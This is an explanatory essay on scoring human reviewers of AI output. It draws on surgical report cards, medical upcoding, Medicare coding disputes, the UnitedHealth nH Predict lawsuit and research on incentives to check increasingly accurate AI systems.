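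Reviewers make mistakes far more often than patients die in surgery, which makes differences in their accuracy easier to detect, but employers usually audit only a small sample of their work. If a moderator gets 95 out of 100 audited posts right, their true accuracy could be from about 89% to 98%. An employer would need to audit about 480 posts to have an 80% chance of detecting that a moderator who is right 92% of the time falls short of a 95% standard, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. At 50 audits a month, that takes nearly ten months. Telling a 92% moderator from a 95% one takes about 1,060 audits of each, because both accuracies have to be estimated.

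The same threshold also produces false alarms. If a firm tests 1,000 moderators who all meet the standard exactly, about 25 will score significantly below it by chance.

Statisticians can reduce false alarms by pulling scores based on few cases towards the average. *Massachusetts cardiac surgery report card* (2005) argues that ordinary regression can exaggerate the differences between hospitals, and that hierarchical models, which do this automatically, should be more accurate. Malamon and colleagues describe a simpler method in the official formula for American transplant programmes, which adds two to both the actual and the expected number of failures, as it does for accepted organs. This would change the surgeon's ratio from 1.25 (5 ÷ 4) to 1.17 (7 ÷ 6). Pulling scores towards the average reduces the penalty for bad luck, and so the motive to avoid risky cases, but it also makes a bad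 surgeon with few patients harder to find.

Jenny Neuburger, a researcher quoted in LSHTM's *Public reporting of death rates is unlikely to identify poorly performing surgeons*, recommends scoring surgeons on "outcomes that are fairly frequent" and scoring the team or hospital when individuals do too few operations. Employers of moderators could do both. If ten moderators each have 50 audits a month, the team has 500, which is enough to judge it. An employer can also audit more of the hard posts, where errors are frequent. A moderator who scores 92% makes 60% more errors than one who scores 95%, the standard. If the same were true on hard posts, where typical moderators might get 20% wrong, the employer could detect the difference with about 100 audits instead of 480. It would have to judge those audits by a lower standard, or moderators would have even more reason to avoid hard posts.

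### Queues that get harder when an AI system takes the easy cases

A surgeon's mix of patients changes slowly, but an employer can change a reviewer's whole queue overnight by letting an AI system decide the cases it is confident about. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) studies this division of work in content moderation, where the software sends a fixed number of its most uncertain posts to moderators and decides the rest. One of the paper's measures of success, "Oracle-Model Collaborative Accuracy", treats the moderator as an oracle who is always right, even about the posts that are hardest for the software.

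The Google DeepMind study that tested a bonus for checking facts also shows how much judging only hard cases can lower people's scores. Jain and colleagues first had several people check each of the 1,918 sentences in their test. They then calculated what would happen if people judged only the 280 sentences on which the AI fact-checker had the least confidence.

| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 least certain | The other 1,638 |
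|---|---|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% | about 82% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% | 60.5% | about 92% |

Dividing the work this way raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, higher than either people or the AI achieved alone. But the people's accuracy fell by more than nine percentage points. Their skill can't have changed, because both figures come from the same answers. If they had needed 80% to earn a bonus, they would have lost it because of the new queue.

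A change in the queue can also hide real improvement. The average reviewer's accuracy on all the sentences rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in a later one, after more practice. In the later round, accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences was 74.1%. If an employer had introduced the AI system between the two rounds, so that reviewers saw only the uncertain sentences, their scores would have fallen slightly even though they had improved.

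An accuracy target that isn't adjusted for difficulty would become harder to meet each time the AI improved and took over more of the easy cases. Reviewers would have a growing reason to refuse or escalate the harder cases that remained, which are the ones the employer most needs them to review.

### Estimating how hard a case is

Exam designers have a well-established way to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In the simplest item response model, the chance of a right answer is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β)), where θ is the person's ability and β is the question's difficulty. The chance is 50% when the two are equal and 88% when ability is two units higher. Researchers can estimate both θ and β from a record of who got which questions right, and θ then serves as a score adjusted for difficulty. More complex versions allow for lucky guesses, which matter when a moderator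 has only two possible verdicts.

In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) tested whether item response models can estimate people's ability and the difficulty of items when nobody knows the right answers. They used six sets of labels that ordinary workers had given to material such as film reviews and photographs of lookalike animals, and fitted the models with and without the correct answers. The models estimated people's relative ability almost as well without the answers in five of the six sets, but they estimated the difficulty of each item less precisely and less consistently.

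These models need several people to judge each item. If only one moderator sees a post and gets it right, nobody can tell whether the moderator was skilled or the post was easy. Most moderation queues would therefore need extra reviews, or seeded cases that many moderators see. The hardest posts are also difficult to place on the scale. *Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control* (2026) applied an item response model to people and AI systems that rated narration for blind viewers, and the hardest items were slightly too hard for most of the raters.

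When the right answers aren't known, an item response model also relies on most reviewers being right most of the time. The same votes would fit just as well if the majority were always wrong and the reviewers who usually agreed with it were the worst. Wullschleger and colleagues avoid this by starting from the majority vote, but they warn that the models could underrate people who hold valid minority views. For example, if the only moderator who speaks Tigrinya is right to disagree with the AI but keeps being outvoted by four colleagues who don't speak it, the model may rate that moderator as less accurate than the others.

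An AI system's confidence is an easier measure of difficulty to obtain, since the software produces it for every case. In the DeepMind study, confidence was the share of up to 50 attempts in which the AI fact-checker reached the same verdict. It predicted the AI's own accuracy well, but people's accuracy fell by only 11 percentage points between the confident and uncertain sentences, while the AI's fell by about 32. If an employer expected people to do only as well as the AI on uncertain sentences, a careless reviewer who got 65% right would look good. The employer needs to measure people's accuracy at each level of the AI's confidence, and again whenever the AI changes.

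AI systems are also poor judges of what people find hard. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 language models to predict the difficulty of exam questions that real students had taken. The models' average score was 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match with the students' order of difficulty and 0 is no relationship. For medical questions, the average was 0.13. GPT-5 scored 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1's 0.44, so greater ability did not reliably help, though newer models may do better. The models' own mistakes were an even worse guide than their predictions, because the models often found questions trivial that were hard for students.

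Disagreement among reviewers is a more direct sign that people find a case hard, but it's unreliable when few people judge each case. If three moderators are each independently right 70% of the time about a yes-or-no question, they will still all agree 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³), and sometimes they will all be wrong. They will agree even more often if they misunderstand a dialect in the same way.

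Disagreement can also come from a bad rule. In *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*, a 2023 paper from Google, Yang, Smart and Theron used Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement between three reviewers' answers in a synthetic set of 1,528 product reviews. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.65 for one question and 0.09 for another, and the researchers took the low value as a possible sign that the question was badly designed. An employer that adjusted reviewers' scores for this disagreement would treat them more fairly but might never fix the question.

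Asking reviewers how hard they found a case is also a problem, because their answers depend partly on their tools. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians rated the difficulty of patient cases from 1 to 4. The average was 1.17 without AI, 1.20 when they saw all the AI's predictions and 1.27 when the AI withheld the ones it was unsure about. These differences are small, but the clinicians couldn't improve their scores by rating cases as harder, as a moderator might if scores were adjusted for difficulty.

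### What a reviewer can still gain by choosing

Surgeons can improve even an adjusted score by turning away patients who are frailer than their records suggest, and moderators could improve theirs by skipping posts that are harder than the software estimates. Suppose the software marks 400 of a moderator's posts as easy, with a 2% chance of error, and 100 as hard, with a 20% chance. These averages are correct, but the moderator can see that half of the "hard" posts are quite clear, with a real error chance of 10%, and the other half are ambiguous, with a chance of 30%.

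| Posts the moderator decides | Accuracy | Actual errors | Expected errors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 94.4% | 28 | 28 | 1.00 |
| All except the 100 marked hard | 98.0% | 8 | 8 | 1.00 |
| All except the 50 ambiguous ones | 97.1% | 13 | 18 | 0.72 |

Adjusting for difficulty removes the reward for skipping every post marked hard, which would have raised an unadjusted score the most. But the moderator can still cut the ratio by more than a quarter by skipping only the ambiguous posts. Skipping a post improves the ratio whenever the moderator's real chance of error on it, divided by the predicted chance, is higher than the moderator's current ratio. The posts that help the moderator's score most when skipped are often the ones where human judgment adds the most.

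Better software would narrow the gap but not close it, since employers keep human reviewers partly to notice what software misses. An employer could get around the problem by randomly choosing some posts that a moderator has to decide and scoring only those, so that skipping other posts wouldn't affect the score. The moderator mustn't know which posts count before deciding whether to skip, so the software would have to wait until the moderator tried to skip one before refusing. The employer would still need hundreds of these posts to judge one moderator, and some would get worse decisions than a specialist would have made, unless a specialist reviewed them afterwards.

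### Imperfect adjustment or none

Defenders of adjusted scores reply that the usual alternative, a raw score, is worse. Even Mohammed and colleagues acknowledge that most people in the field consider adjusted comparisons less biased than unadjusted ones. New York's adjusted results also predicted later patients' outcomes. Jha and Epstein's *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery* (2006) found that patients who chose a top-performing surgeon or hospital from the latest report were about half as likely to die as those who chose one from the bottom quarter. *Reproducibility of Hospital Rankings* reports that surgeons with better technical skills have better adjusted results, and concludes that these results measure quality even though the rankings are unreliable. But Straight Statistics' *The coding maze* reports that English hospitals' ratios often differed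 sharply from the regulator's assessments.

A simple calculation supports the defenders of adjustment. Suppose two equally skilled moderators are each right on 98% of easy posts and 70% of hard ones. If hard posts make up 5% of one moderator's queue and 40% of the other's, their scores are 96.6% and 86.8%. Even if the software recognises only half of the hard posts in each queue, adjusting for the ones it recognises cuts the unfair gap from 9.8 percentage points to about 5.5.

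The defence fails if the software is worse at detecting difficulty in one queue than in the other. Suppose the second moderator works in a language that the software handles badly, so it detects none of the hard posts in that queue but still detects half of those in the first moderator's. Adjustment then widens the gap to about 10.3 points, because only the first moderator gets credit for difficulty. The same problem arises with Mohammed and colleagues' two hospitals. An employer could check for it by having bilingual experts rate the difficulty of a sample of posts from both queues and comparing their ratings with the software's.

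## Whether reviewers can record cases as harder than they are

When an employer adjusts scores for difficulty, the cheapest source for the measure of difficulty is often the person who handled the case. That person can then improve the score without improving the work. Suppose five of a surgeon's patients die when a risk model predicts four deaths, a ratio of actual to predicted deaths of 1.25. The surgeon's staff then record one more illness for each of 20 patients. If each entry raises a patient's predicted risk of death from 2% to 7%, the model now predicts five deaths and the ratio falls to 1.0, although the number of actual deaths hasn't changed.

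Recording those illnesses improves the score by the same amount whether or not the patients have them. If they don't, this is upcoding, which means recording a case as harder or more severe than it is to gain credit or money. If they do, and the staff used to leave the illnesses out, the new records are more accurate than the old ones.

### New York's patients became sicker on paper

In 1995, Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld pointed out that New York's bypass patients seemed to be getting sicker quickly. Between 1989 and 1991, the share of patients recorded as having kidney failure rose from 0.4% to 2.8%, heart failure from 1.7% to 7.6%, and chronic lung disease from 6.9% to 17.4%. Heart failure doesn't become four times as common in two years, so most of the change probably came from how hospitals filled in the forms.

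By New York's own figures, the actual death rate after bypass surgery fell from 3.52% to 2.78% between 1989 and 1992, a drop of 21%, while the risk-adjusted rate fell by 41%. The adjusted rate fell further because the model's predicted death rate rose by about a third. If patients were really no sicker in 1992 than in 1989, the true improvement was 21%, and better or inflated records account for about half of the adjusted fall.

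Recording more illnesses can't account for all of the fall in New York's bypass deaths. Peterson and colleagues found that deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% among the state's older patients between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. These are plain counts of deaths, which don't depend on how many illnesses are recorded.

The officials who ran the programme replied that hospitals used to under-report illnesses and that the state had changed some of its definitions. This is plausible, because hospitals leave out a lot when the records have few consequences for them. OHE's *To Publish Or Not* (2004), a British review of published hospital results, cites work by Green and Wintfeld showing that serious under-reporting of patients' other illnesses had distorted adjusted death rates in California.

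New York also had independent auditors compare a sample of entries with patients' medical records, according to Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono (1996), who had all worked on the programme. The death rate predicted from the audited data never differed significantly from the rate predicted from the hospitals' submissions, but two hospitals had to recode some of their data.

This is good evidence against widespread invention, but the first audit took place in 1989 and annual audits began only in 1992, so much of the rise that Green and Wintfeld described may have gone unaudited at the time. The auditors also relied on records written by the hospitals' own doctors, so they could catch a clerk who entered a disease that no doctor had mentioned, but not a doctor who recorded a smoker's cough as chronic lung disease.

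Even honest record-keeping can be one-sided. *Risk-Adjusted Mortality*, a study of one hospital's data, identifies the illnesses most associated with a higher risk category. It notes that hospitals already teach doctors to document conditions that raise payment, and suggests also teaching them to document conditions that raise the risk of death. A hospital that did this might never record anything false, but it would look hardest for the omissions that hurt its score.

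Whether filling in old omissions helps an employer depends on the comparison it wants to make. If every hospital goes from recording half of its patients' illnesses to recording nearly all of them, comparisons between hospitals become fairer, but comparisons with earlier years become less reliable because part of the apparent improvement comes from more complete records.

### When recorded illness brings in money

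There is much more evidence on payment. Private insurers cover more than half of Medicare's members, and Medicare pays them more for people with more recorded illnesses. Traditional Medicare is a useful comparison because most of its payments to doctors and hospitals don't depend on recorded diagnoses.

People in private plans and people in traditional Medicare may not be equally ill. To account for this, Geruso and Layton, in *Upcoding* (2020), tracked the average recorded risk of everyone in a local area as more of them joined private plans. Moving people between insurers doesn't make an area's population sicker, so a rise in its average suggests a change in recording. They found that the same people generate risk scores 6% to 16% higher in private plans than they would in traditional Medicare. Insurers owned by doctors had the highest scores, according to UT Austin's *Upcoding inflates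 Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015), which makes sense because these insurers have more influence over what doctors write down.

MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, estimates that Medicare will pay private plans $76 billion more in 2026 than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare. Of that, $22 billion is because the plans record more illness. MedPAC expects the plans' risk scores to be about 10% too high before a standard 5.9% cut, and about 4% too high after it.

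The insurance industry disputes this. In *MedPAC*, a memo for an alliance that promotes private plans, Buck (2026) cites an analysis by leaders of the agency that runs Medicare that put the difference in recording at only 1.5% to 2%. The commission MedPAC also doesn't call the whole $22 billion fraud. It lists more thorough documentation and fraudulent diagnoses among the causes, and says they often can't be separated with the available data.

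MedPAC attributes a much larger sum, $57 billion, to private plans tending to attract people who cost less than their risk scores predict. Some of this is unrelated to insurers' choices, but it suggests that an employer worried about gaming should watch who handles which cases at least as closely as how the cases are labeled.

Hospitals had a similar incentive to record cases as harder than they were after 1983, when Medicare began paying them a fixed amount for each type of case. The Office of Inspector General, which investigates waste and fraud in federal health programmes, had people recode a sample of records without knowing what the hospital had billed. Of the bills from 1985, 20.8% had errors that changed the payment, and 61.7% of those errors favoured the hospital. Careless mistakes should go each way about equally often, so the imbalance points to some self-interest. But more than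 a third of the errors cost the hospital money, so much of the miscoding was accidental.

By 1988, the share of bills with such errors had fallen to 14.7%, but recorded severity was still rising. Carter, Newhouse and Relles (1991), in *Has DRG creep crept*, examined a 3.3% rise in the average payment weight of Medicare's hospital patients between 1987 and 1988. About half of the rise came from patients who needed more care, and the other half came from changes in coding and administration. The full rise cost Medicare $1.5 billion. *Trends in Diagnosis Related Groups for Inpatient Admissions* compared billing codes with separate measures of illness at American hospitals between 2012 and 2016. The codes showed growing severity, but patients' scores for other illnesses rose in only four of 20 groups of conditions and fell in six.

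### Fewer readmissions or more codes

Reviewers are more likely to face a target than a payment for each diagnosis, so the closest medical comparison is a Medicare programme that penalises hospitals if too many patients return within 30 days of leaving. The programme adjusts for how ill the patients were, so a hospital can do better either by preventing returns or by recording more illness.

After Congress created the programme, adjusted readmission rates fell and recorded illness rose. According to the University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction*, the number of secondary diagnoses coded rose by 39% at hospitals in the programme and by 20% at hospitals outside it. One would expect this difference if hospitals were responding to the penalties.

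Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019), in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated*, traced part of the apparent fall in readmissions to a change in Medicare's electronic claim form. The old form had room for at most ten diagnoses. A new form allowed more from January 2011, at about the time that readmissions began to fall. The researchers recalculated the rates using only the first nine diagnoses on each claim. According to RevCycleIntelligence, a trade news site, the fall became meaningfully smaller within months of the change. Hospitals could therefore have seemed to improve even if they recorded diagnoses honestly.

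MedPAC also considers how much of the later decline in readmissions came from coding, and says that hospitals may have coded more completely as more of their income came to depend on it. An employer could create a similar false impression of improvement by adding a "sarcasm" or "dialect" tag to its review software and using it in the difficulty model. Moderators' scores could then rise the following month even if none of them had tried to raise them.

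Hospitals can also change which group a patient counts in, for example by giving the sickest pneumonia patients a different main diagnosis to protect their pneumonia results. *Changes in coding of pneumonia and impact on the hospital readmission reduction program* tested for this using a narrow and a broad definition of pneumonia. While hospitals were preparing for the penalties, readmissions fell by 1.07 percentage points a year under the narrow definition and 1.28 under the broad one. If hospitals had been moving their worst cases into neighbouring categories, the improvement should have been smaller under the broad definition.

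English hospitals didn't gain from recoding either. A national system alerts them when deaths from a condition look too high. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* reports that most of the hospitals examined after alerts for heart attacks and sepsis seem to have changed some of their data. The changes made their ratios of actual to expected deaths 1% to 5% worse. These hospitals faced an audit of their coding, which may have discouraged them from recording anything they couldn't defend.

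### What a reviewer could relabel

Content moderators may be able to tag a post as ambiguous, set its severity or choose which rule to judge it by. A clinician reviewing insurance denials could mark a file as complex, and a radiologist could record that a scan was blurred. If any of these entries changes the expected number of errors, the reviewer has some control over the score.

The moderator in the earlier example has 80 clear posts and 20 ambiguous ones, and typical moderators at the firm get 2% of the clear posts and 30% of the ambiguous ones wrong. This time, the moderator tags ten of the clear posts as ambiguous.

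| | Clear posts | Ambiguous posts | Expected errors | Actual errors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest labels | 80 | 20 | 7.6 | 8 | 1.05 |
| Ten posts relabelled | 70 | 30 | 10.4 | 8 | 0.77 |

To reach 0.77 honestly, the moderator would have had to avoid about two of the eight errors. Reaching it by relabelling posts as harder takes ten clicks, and the safest posts to relabel are the ones the moderator is surest about.

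If everyone did this, the expected error rate for "ambiguous" posts in the employer's model would eventually fall to about 21%, because a third of those posts would really be clear. An average moderator who relabels would return to a ratio of 1.0, but one who labels honestly would make 7.6 errors against an expected 5.7, a ratio of 1.33. Honest moderators would then have to inflate their labels to look average, and the employer would no longer know which posts were hard.

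Reviewers can also make a case look harder by choosing which rule to apply. A moderator could judge a photograph of a dead body under a rule on graphic images, where mistakes are rare, or under one on glorifying violence, where they are common. Choosing the second rule earns more allowance for error, but it is riskier than a false "ambiguous" tag because many quality teams count using the wrong rule as a mistake in itself.

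There seem to be no documented cases of content moderators or data labellers inflating difficulty to improve an accuracy score. This is weak evidence that they wouldn't, because few employers seem to adjust scores for difficulty, so most reviewers have nothing to gain from it yet. In medicine, recorded difficulty rises once something depends on it, but the evidence gives no reliable estimate of how much of the rise is dishonest.

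### Making difficulty hard to inflate

The most direct way to keep moderators from exaggerating a post's difficulty is to fix the rating before anyone is assigned the post, using software or earlier reviews of similar posts. But the software may miss what makes a post hard, such as a Tigrinya caption whose meaning changes in translation.

If reviewers record difficulty themselves, the employer can at least control when they do it. Timing matters in heart surgery because a patient may arrive with kidney failure or develop it because of the operation, and a model that doesn't distinguish between the two gives a surgeon credit for causing a complication. For its report on 1994 and 1995, PHC4, the agency behind Pennsylvania's report cards, counted kidney failure and cardiogenic shock only if they had occurred before surgery. California's hospital records mark whether each diagnosis was present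 on admission. *Impact of date stamping on patient safety measurement in patients undergoing CABG* followed earlier work in which the same researchers found that using this information substantially changed hospitals' rankings. An employer could similarly lock a moderator's difficulty label before revealing whether the verdict was right. Otherwise, the moderator could label a post "ambiguous" after the verdict is overturned on appeal. But locking the label doesn't stop a moderator from exaggerating the difficulty at the start.

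Another defence is to have someone who isn't scored record the difficulty. Doing this for every post would cost nearly as much as reviewing everything twice. But a score based on audits needs difficulty ratings only for the audited posts, perhaps 50 a month, and an auditor has to read those anyway. The auditor should rate the difficulty before seeing the moderator's verdict, since a post may seem harder once somebody has got it wrong, and a mistake looks more forgivable on a post that seems hard. Auditors who are friendly with the moderators, or whose firm earns more when its scores are high, may still rate posts as harder than they are.

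Employers can also let moderators label their own posts and check a random sample, as the Inspector General did with hospital bills. In the example above, an expert who rechecked five of the 30 "ambiguous" posts would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one of the ten false labels. But if experts disagree with even a tenth of honest labels, an expert who checked five of an honest moderator's labels would disagree with at least one about 41% of the time. So the employer would need to check many labels to see whether the errors mostly favour the moderator. If it punished individual mistakes instead, moderators might stop using the "ambiguous" label even for posts that are ambiguous.

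Geruso proposed that Medicare give less weight to the conditions that are easiest to manipulate. Medicare has since phased in a risk model designed to reduce the effect of differences in coding, and MedPAC estimates that it cut the gap in risk scores by 2.9 percentage points in each year of the phase-in. The same approach would make scores less fair to moderators with hard queues. If the employer counted an "ambiguous" post as having a 16% chance of error instead of 30%, relabelling a post would improve a moderator's score by half as much. But an average moderator with 20 ambiguous posts in 100 would have a ratio of actual to expected errors of 1.58, while an average moderator with none would still have 1.0.

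Cutting every reviewer's recorded difficulty by the same percentage would be cheaper but cruder. Medicare cuts the risk scores of all private plans by 5.9%. In 2024, that was too much for the plans covering 16% of members, because their extra coding was below that level. It was far too little for eight insurers whose scores were more than 20% above those in traditional Medicare.

An employer may still want moderators to say when a post is hard, because this helps it find specialists and fix confusing rules. It could keep the "ambiguous" button for those purposes and leave it out of the score. Moderators' only reason to press it falsely would then be to get rid of a post. But if someone like Aman had a run of ambiguous posts that the software had marked as easy, the score would make no allowance for them.

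## Who decides what the right answer was

Even a score adjusted for difficulty needs someone to judge which decisions were mistakes. Surgeons can be scored on patient deaths, which nobody disputes. But the right verdict on an AI system's output is often a matter of opinion, so a reviewer's score depends on whose opinion the employer uses.

### Agreement with the AI

An employer can avoid paying for a second opinion by treating the AI's answer as the right one. A US lawsuit over rehabilitation care concerns a similar practice. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group acquired in 2020, manages care after hospital stays for private Medicare plans. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, where people recover from injuries such as a broken leg.

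Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. Potter, a critic of health insurers, takes this from the health news site STAT.

On a single 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours, so the target presumably applied to averages. An employee with 20 such patients would have 340 projected days and a margin of 3.4 days. One patient who needed ten extra days would put the employee over that margin unless others went home early. The projection also reflects how long similar patients stayed, so an employee scored on matching it gets no credit for noticing that a patient is unusual.

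UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict software decides anyone's coverage, and a company spokesperson has said the same publicly, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, and about 122 doctors called medical directors. Coordinators can approve care but can't deny it. If they can't tell whether care is necessary, they refer the file to a medical director, who decides without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the software to plan discharges and to help choose when to review a patient's stay.

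Both accounts could be true. Coordinators influence which files reach a doctor and when, so a target for them could lead to more denials even if every doctor judged independently. Only escalated files can be denied in this system, and a coordinator under pressure to shorten stays would have a reason to escalate files they could have approved.

The company didn't want to hand over the coordinators' performance measures, arguing that these could not show how medical directors made decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required it to produce them. The order covers records of evaluation, pay and discipline from November 2017 onwards, for coordinators and for medical directors who make recommendations on this care. naviHealth began working for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, so the records might show how the company scored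 staff before and after that.

The judge also cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. UnitedHealth points out that the investigation covered other software too. The rise therefore can't be used to measure the effect of a target for coordinators.

Patients' families filed the suit in November 2023. A judge dismissed most of their claims in February 2025, but let them argue that UnitedHealth broke a promise in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of 31 December for the families to ask to sue on behalf of all affected members, and an expected trial-ready date of December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because a September *Scheduling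 Order* (2026) gave the families' experts another month. Georgetown Law's list of filings through 18 September shows no ruling on whether the case can proceed as a class action.

### Agreement with an auditor

In 2019, the journalist Casey Newton described in *The Verge* how Cognizant, a contractor in Phoenix, scored people who moderated Facebook posts. Each week, a Cognizant auditor checked about 50 or 60 of a moderator's roughly 1,500 decisions, and Facebook's staff checked some of the auditor's decisions. The target score was 95%. One moderator complained that the score measured only agreement, so allowing an obvious drug sale counted as correct if the auditor allowed it too. Moderators argued with auditors over lost points, and one former auditor said some moderators had threatened him.

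A simple calculation supports the moderator's complaint. Suppose a moderator and an auditor are each right on 95% of yes-or-no decisions, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). If the auditor's answers are treated as correct, the moderator scores 90.5% despite meeting the 95% standard.

Hard posts make this worse. If the auditor is right on 70% of them and a specialist on 90%, the two agree on only 66%. A less skilled moderator who has learned to predict the auditor's verdicts could score close to 100%. The specialist then has a reason to avoid the posts where their knowledge is most useful.

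Letting moderators contest marks can correct much of the error. In the first example, the auditor wrongly marks down 4.75 decisions in every 100. If the moderator contests all of these and wins, the score rises to 95.25%, slightly above the true figure because moderators don't contest errors in their favour. But contesting marks takes time and confidence, so two equally accurate moderators could get different scores if one contests more marks.

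Little seems to have been published since 2019 about how often moderators contest their scores or how often they succeed. TSPA's guide has no procedure for a moderator who disagrees with an auditor. Vivian's account from Nairobi suggests that some moderators now disagree with automated checks as well as with people.

Auditors and moderators can also share a mistake. TSPA gives the example of a training update that doesn't reach one office, so everyone there makes the same error. If the auditors work in that office, the error won't lower anyone's score. If they work elsewhere, the whole office's scores will fall, even though no moderator has become less careful.

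### Outcomes that only some decisions produce

An employer could score decisions by their outcomes instead of by opinion, but many decisions never produce an outcome that anyone can check. For example, a bail judge can be proved wrong for releasing someone but not for jailing someone, so a score based on outcomes would miss every mistaken detention.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues partly got around it with records from New York City, where strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. If a lenient judge releases 90% of defendants and a strict one 80%, researchers can start with the lenient judge's releases and have an algorithm remove the defendants it rates riskiest until 80% of the original group remain. They know how the remaining defendants behaved, so they can compare the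 algorithm's choices with the strict judge's. But the method can't show what would have happened to defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed.

Appeals also leave most decisions unchecked. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that about 90% of the denials patients challenged were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 patients denied, 20 would appeal and 18 would win. Those appeals don't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were right. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the "90% error rate" that critics quote could be far too high for denials in general. Some patients may also have been too ill to appeal.

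The appeal rate is higher across private Medicare plans as a whole. According to Potter, the plans denied 3.2 million requests in 2023, patients appealed about 12% of those denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. Appeals therefore reversed about one denial in ten, and if they were decided correctly, at least that share of denials was wrong. At an appeal rate of 0.2%, however, a clinician who wrongly denied care to 500 patients would expect to learn of only about one of those errors.

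When the reviewer is the only person looking for the AI's mistakes, the count of mistakes depends on the reviewer's effort. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, points out that an institution sees only the errors its reviewers detect. Suppose an AI system makes 200 errors. Reviewers who catch 80% of them will report 160, while reviewers who catch 40% will report 80. A manager who saw the number fall from 160 to 80 might conclude that the AI had improved, even though missed errors had risen from 40 to 120.

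### Why plain accuracy rewards sign-off

Even an employer that knows every right answer can create a bad incentive by scoring reviewers only on the percentage they get right. If 2% of the AI's outputs are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything scores 98% without reading anything. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of the AI's errors but wrongly rejects 2% of its good outputs scores 97.6%.

Out of 1,000 outputs, the careful reviewer stops 16 of the AI's 20 errors but wrongly rejects about 20 of the 980 good ones. Plain accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, so having the reviewer appears slightly worse than having no reviewer. But the organisation is better off with the reviewer if missing an error does more than 1.25 times as much harm as rejecting a good output.

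In general, checking raises accuracy only when *p* × *d* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *f*, where *p* is the AI's error rate, *d* is the share of errors the reviewer catches and *f* is the share of good output the reviewer wrongly rejects. For this reviewer, the AI has to be wrong on more than about 2.4% of outputs. If the AI improves and its error rate falls below that, the reviewer's work looks harmful, even if the reviewer is as skilled as before.

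People tend to follow AI advice even when their own judgment would have been better, as Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) note in *When Thinking Pays Off*. Scoring reviewers on plain accuracy gives them another reason to follow the AI.

Seeded errors can reverse the ranking:

| Queue | Approves everything | Checks each output |
|---|---|---|
| No seeded errors | 98.0% | 97.6% |
| 1% seeded errors | 97.0% | 97.5% |
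| 20% seeded errors | 78.4% | 94.1% |

These figures assume that the reviewer catches seeded errors as often as real ones. In this example, one seeded error per 200 outputs is enough to put the careful reviewer ahead. But at that rate, it would take a long time to collect enough seeded errors to judge one person, and a gap of half a percentage point may not be worth the effort of checking.

### Paying people to look for rare mistakes

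Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, have studied how much an employer would have to pay to make checking worthwhile. In 2025, they described a "human-AI contracting paradox", in which motivating people to check an AI system becomes more expensive as the system gets better.

As a simplification, suppose the reviewer never rejects a correct output. The reviewer values the time and effort of checking an output at *k*, and the employer pays a bonus *B* for each correct final decision. Checking changes the result only if the AI was wrong and the reviewer notices, which has probability *p* × *d*. The reviewer therefore gains from checking only if *p* × *d* × *B* is greater than *k*, so the bonus has to be more than *k* ÷ (*p* × *d*).

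If checking costs the reviewer 10 cents of effort and catches 80% of errors, the bonus has to exceed $1.25 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time. At a 2% error rate, it has to exceed $6.25, and at 0.1%, $125. The employer pays this bonus on almost every output, because the AI is almost always right. At the 0.1% error rate, someone who reviewed 500 outputs would earn more than $60,000 a day.

No employer would pay that. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, a company in this position might delay adopting the AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. The magazine recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. If all the errors in our 2% example fell within a recognisable tenth of the outputs, the error rate there would be 20%. The employer would then need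 a bonus of only about 63 cents, and could pay it only on those outputs.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved that ordinary spot checks don't solve the problem. An employer that checks one decision in ten has to pay a bonus ten times as large to give reviewers the same motive. They also showed that the cost of any payment rule based only on accuracy grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

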